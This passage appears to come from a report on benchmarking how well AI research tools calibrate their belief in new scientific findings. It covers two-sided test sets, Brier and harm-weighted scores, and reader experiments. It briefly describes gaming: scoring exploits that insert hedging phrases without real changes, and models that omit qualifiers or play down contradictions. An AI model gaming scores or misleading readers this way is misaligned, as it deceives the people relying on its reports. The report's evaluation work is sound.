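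*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured how models react to new findings, using a benchmark called EDB-Bio. The team showed models one biological result at a time and compared each change in the stated probability with how often the hypothesis proved true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1, from 0.13 for a small untrained model to 0.89 for one that the team had trained on the task. Another of the trained models had the best Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, but a slope of only 0.41, so a tool can forecast well and still overreact to new results.

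Evaluators should run each version several times to measure random variation, and include a version with an irrelevant sentence added. One experiment in *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Adding an explanation of why a planned change should work reduced the disagreement between repeated forecasts by 64.5%. An explanation borrowed from another case reduced it by 59%, and neither made the forecasts detectably more accurate.

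The edit must not leave other clues. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), an agent detected a swap in the data from a file name stored inside a compressed file, so the researchers rewrote every version, including the original, with the same software. An edit to a paper's date also has to cover the reference list, and the tool should search a closed collection so that it can't find the real paper. People should also check the edits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared harmless edits with edits that damaged a paper's reasoning, and its annotators judged 88% of the reasoning edits to be correct.

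### A two-sided test set

A good test mixes new findings that failed, new findings that held up, and old practices that a new trial overturned, because a test made up only of failed findings would give a high score to a tool that doubts everything. The invented example below has ten items. Each percentage is the probability a tool gives to the new result being right. For the last two items, the new result is that an old practice does not work.

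| New result | Later evidence | Doubts everything new | Believes everything new | Calibrated tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement trial, 60 patients | Failed | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Surprising psychology result, p = 0.04 | Failed | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Gene linked to depression, small sample | Failed | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Cancer drug, phase II trial | Failed | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Diet trial, 2,000 people | Failed | 10% | 90% | 75% |
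| Small physiotherapy trial | Held up | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Economics experiment, p = 0.01 | Held up | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Survey experiment, p < 0.001 | Held up | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Large trial against a common heart drug | Practice reversed | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Large trial against a common knee operation | Practice reversed | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.41** | **0.41** | **0.20** |

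The two blanket rules score the same because five of the new results were right and five were wrong. Both do much worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The calibrated tool misjudges the diet and physiotherapy trials, but its probabilities match the outcomes. One in four of the claims it rated at 25% was right, as were one in two of those it rated at 50% and three in four of those it rated at 75%. On the five failures alone, blanket doubt would score 0.01 and the calibrated tool 0.20, so a test that included only failures would pick the wrong tool.

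Replication projects can supply the first two groups. For the third, evaluators could use the published list of 396 reversals or the 1,709 guideline changes that Zeng and colleagues collected. Zeng and colleagues also asked each question with only the old recommendation and with no guidance, which lets evaluators isolate the effect of the new evidence. Vladika and colleagues scored answers to 512 questions against both the old verdict and the new one.

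A full-size set should include trials that seemed to overturn an old practice but later proved wrong, such as the 19 that systematic reviews refuted. Without them, a tool could score perfectly on trials against old practices by always believing them. Thelwall's test of retractions similarly included both retracted articles and articles that no journal had retracted.

### Small samples, definitions and drifting base rates

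Claims with a known outcome are not a random sample. SCORE's teams finished more replications of studies that were cheap and easy to repeat. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions and could use only about a tenth of them, because the others lacked a closely matching result or failed later checks. The models' forecasts also tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions, so the remaining questions may have been easier than average. Evaluators should publish how many claims they dropped at each step and why.

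A tool's score can depend on how replication success is defined. SCORE's thirteen measures gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% for the same studies, so a tool calibrated to one measure would look badly wrong on another. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Results for SCORE replication studies*, examine meta-analysis as a measure of success. This measure can be very lenient. Suppose an original study finds an effect 4 standard errors from zero, and a replication of the same size finds exactly zero. The combined effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is still significant, so the replication counts as a success. Evaluators should tell the tool which measure they will use, or ask it for a full range of likely effects, from which they can calculate any measure.

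Many test sets are also too small. In the third round of the replicability challenge, 46% of 41 claims replicated. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 41), or about 15 percentage points, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 61%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 claims.

Base rates can also drift as research practices change. The Center for Open Science reports that annual scientific output has more than doubled since 2000, to over 10 million publications in 2024, and warns that AI-assisted and AI-written papers may overwhelm journals' ability to review them. Suppose AI lets researchers test many more unlikely hypotheses, and the share of tested hypotheses that are true falls from 10% to 5%. With 30% power, the probability that a significant finding is true drops from 40% to 24%, so a tool that still assigns 40% will be overconfident. Better-powered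 AI-run studies could instead raise the probability. Evaluators should therefore add new claims regularly and report calibration separately from the ability to rank claims, since a drift in base rates can ruin calibration without affecting ranking.

### Weighting errors by harm

The Brier score weights mistakes about a memory experiment and a heart drug equally. To account for harm, evaluators can use the earlier threshold for action, C / (B + C), where B is what readers lose by ignoring a true result and C is what they lose by acting on a false one. They would set B and C for each item before seeing any tool's answers, then assume that readers act when the tool's probability reaches the threshold, and add up the losses.

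Suppose most errors in the ten-item set count as 1 unit of harm. Missing either reversal counts as 5, because patients go on receiving a harmful treatment. Believing the supplement trial also counts as 5, because some patients give up a treatment that works. A tool that doubts everything new then scores 13, one that believes everything new scores 9, and the calibrated tool scores 3. A tool that answers 50% to everything scores only 4, because the thresholds prevent the worst mistakes even when the forecasts contain no information. Evaluators should therefore report the harm score alongside the Brier score rather than in place of it.

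The weight on each item's squared error should depend on what is at stake in that item and should be the same whether the finding turns out to be true or false. Multiplying the squared error by 5 whenever a true finding gets too low a probability would reward exaggeration. For a claim with a 40% chance of being true, the tool would get its best expected score by saying 77%.

### What readers take from the wording

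A tool can produce the right probability and still mislead the many people who read only its text. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, warns that models can omit qualifiers and play down contradictions. In the guideline tests by Zeng and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the cases where new advice replaced old, but fully included only 41% of them in its answers.

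The most direct test is an experiment with readers. Evaluators would randomly give some people the tool's answer about the back-pain trial and others the trial's abstract. They would ask each person how likely a second trial is to find a benefit, how large that benefit will be, and whether they would take the extract. They can score those replies against the outcome, as they do the tool's forecasts. If the tool gives a probability of 40% and its readers come away believing it is 80%, the wording has failed to convey the estimate. The readers should include specialists, who may further discount an estimate the tool has already shrunk.

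A score that rewards caution is easy to game. *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether models carry a change through a whole scientific manuscript, first ran simple programs designed to exploit its scoring, including one that inserted hedging phrases without making any real changes. Similarly, a program that added "more research is needed" to every sentence could do well on a test that counts caveats, but it would do badly in the reader experiment on a two-sided set because readers would doubt the true findings too.

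### What current benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for research agents mostly score the quality of the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses DeepResearch Bench, which scores comprehensiveness, insight and citations. *Super Research* (2026) also scores objectivity and flags reports that rely on a single source throughout, which could catch an answer based on one unreplicated trial. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports in pairs, and its automated judge agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. But people may prefer the more confident of two reports even when it is wrong.

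Benchmarks for predicting experiments can check answers against actual results. *SciPredict*, from Scale Labs, uses 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models stayed near 20% however predictable the experts considered the outcome. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific events. The best model at predicting whether an advance would happen was right 53% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all six tested.

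| Benchmark | Outcomes unknown to the model | Changes one thing at a time | Penalises both blanket trust and blanket doubt | Scores the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | No | No | No | Quality only |
| *Super Research* | No | No | No | Quality only |
| CompareDR | No | No | No | Quality only |
| SciPredict | Yes | No | No | No |
| CUSP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vivalt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
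| EDB-Bio | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicting Replicability Challenge | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The Predicting Replicability Challenge comes closest to a time-split test of unreplicated findings. But the Center for Open Science supplied the claims and asked only for the probability that each would replicate. A research tool also has to find the study, find out whether anyone has repeated it, and explain the result to a reader. It could fail at any of these steps even if its forecasts were good.
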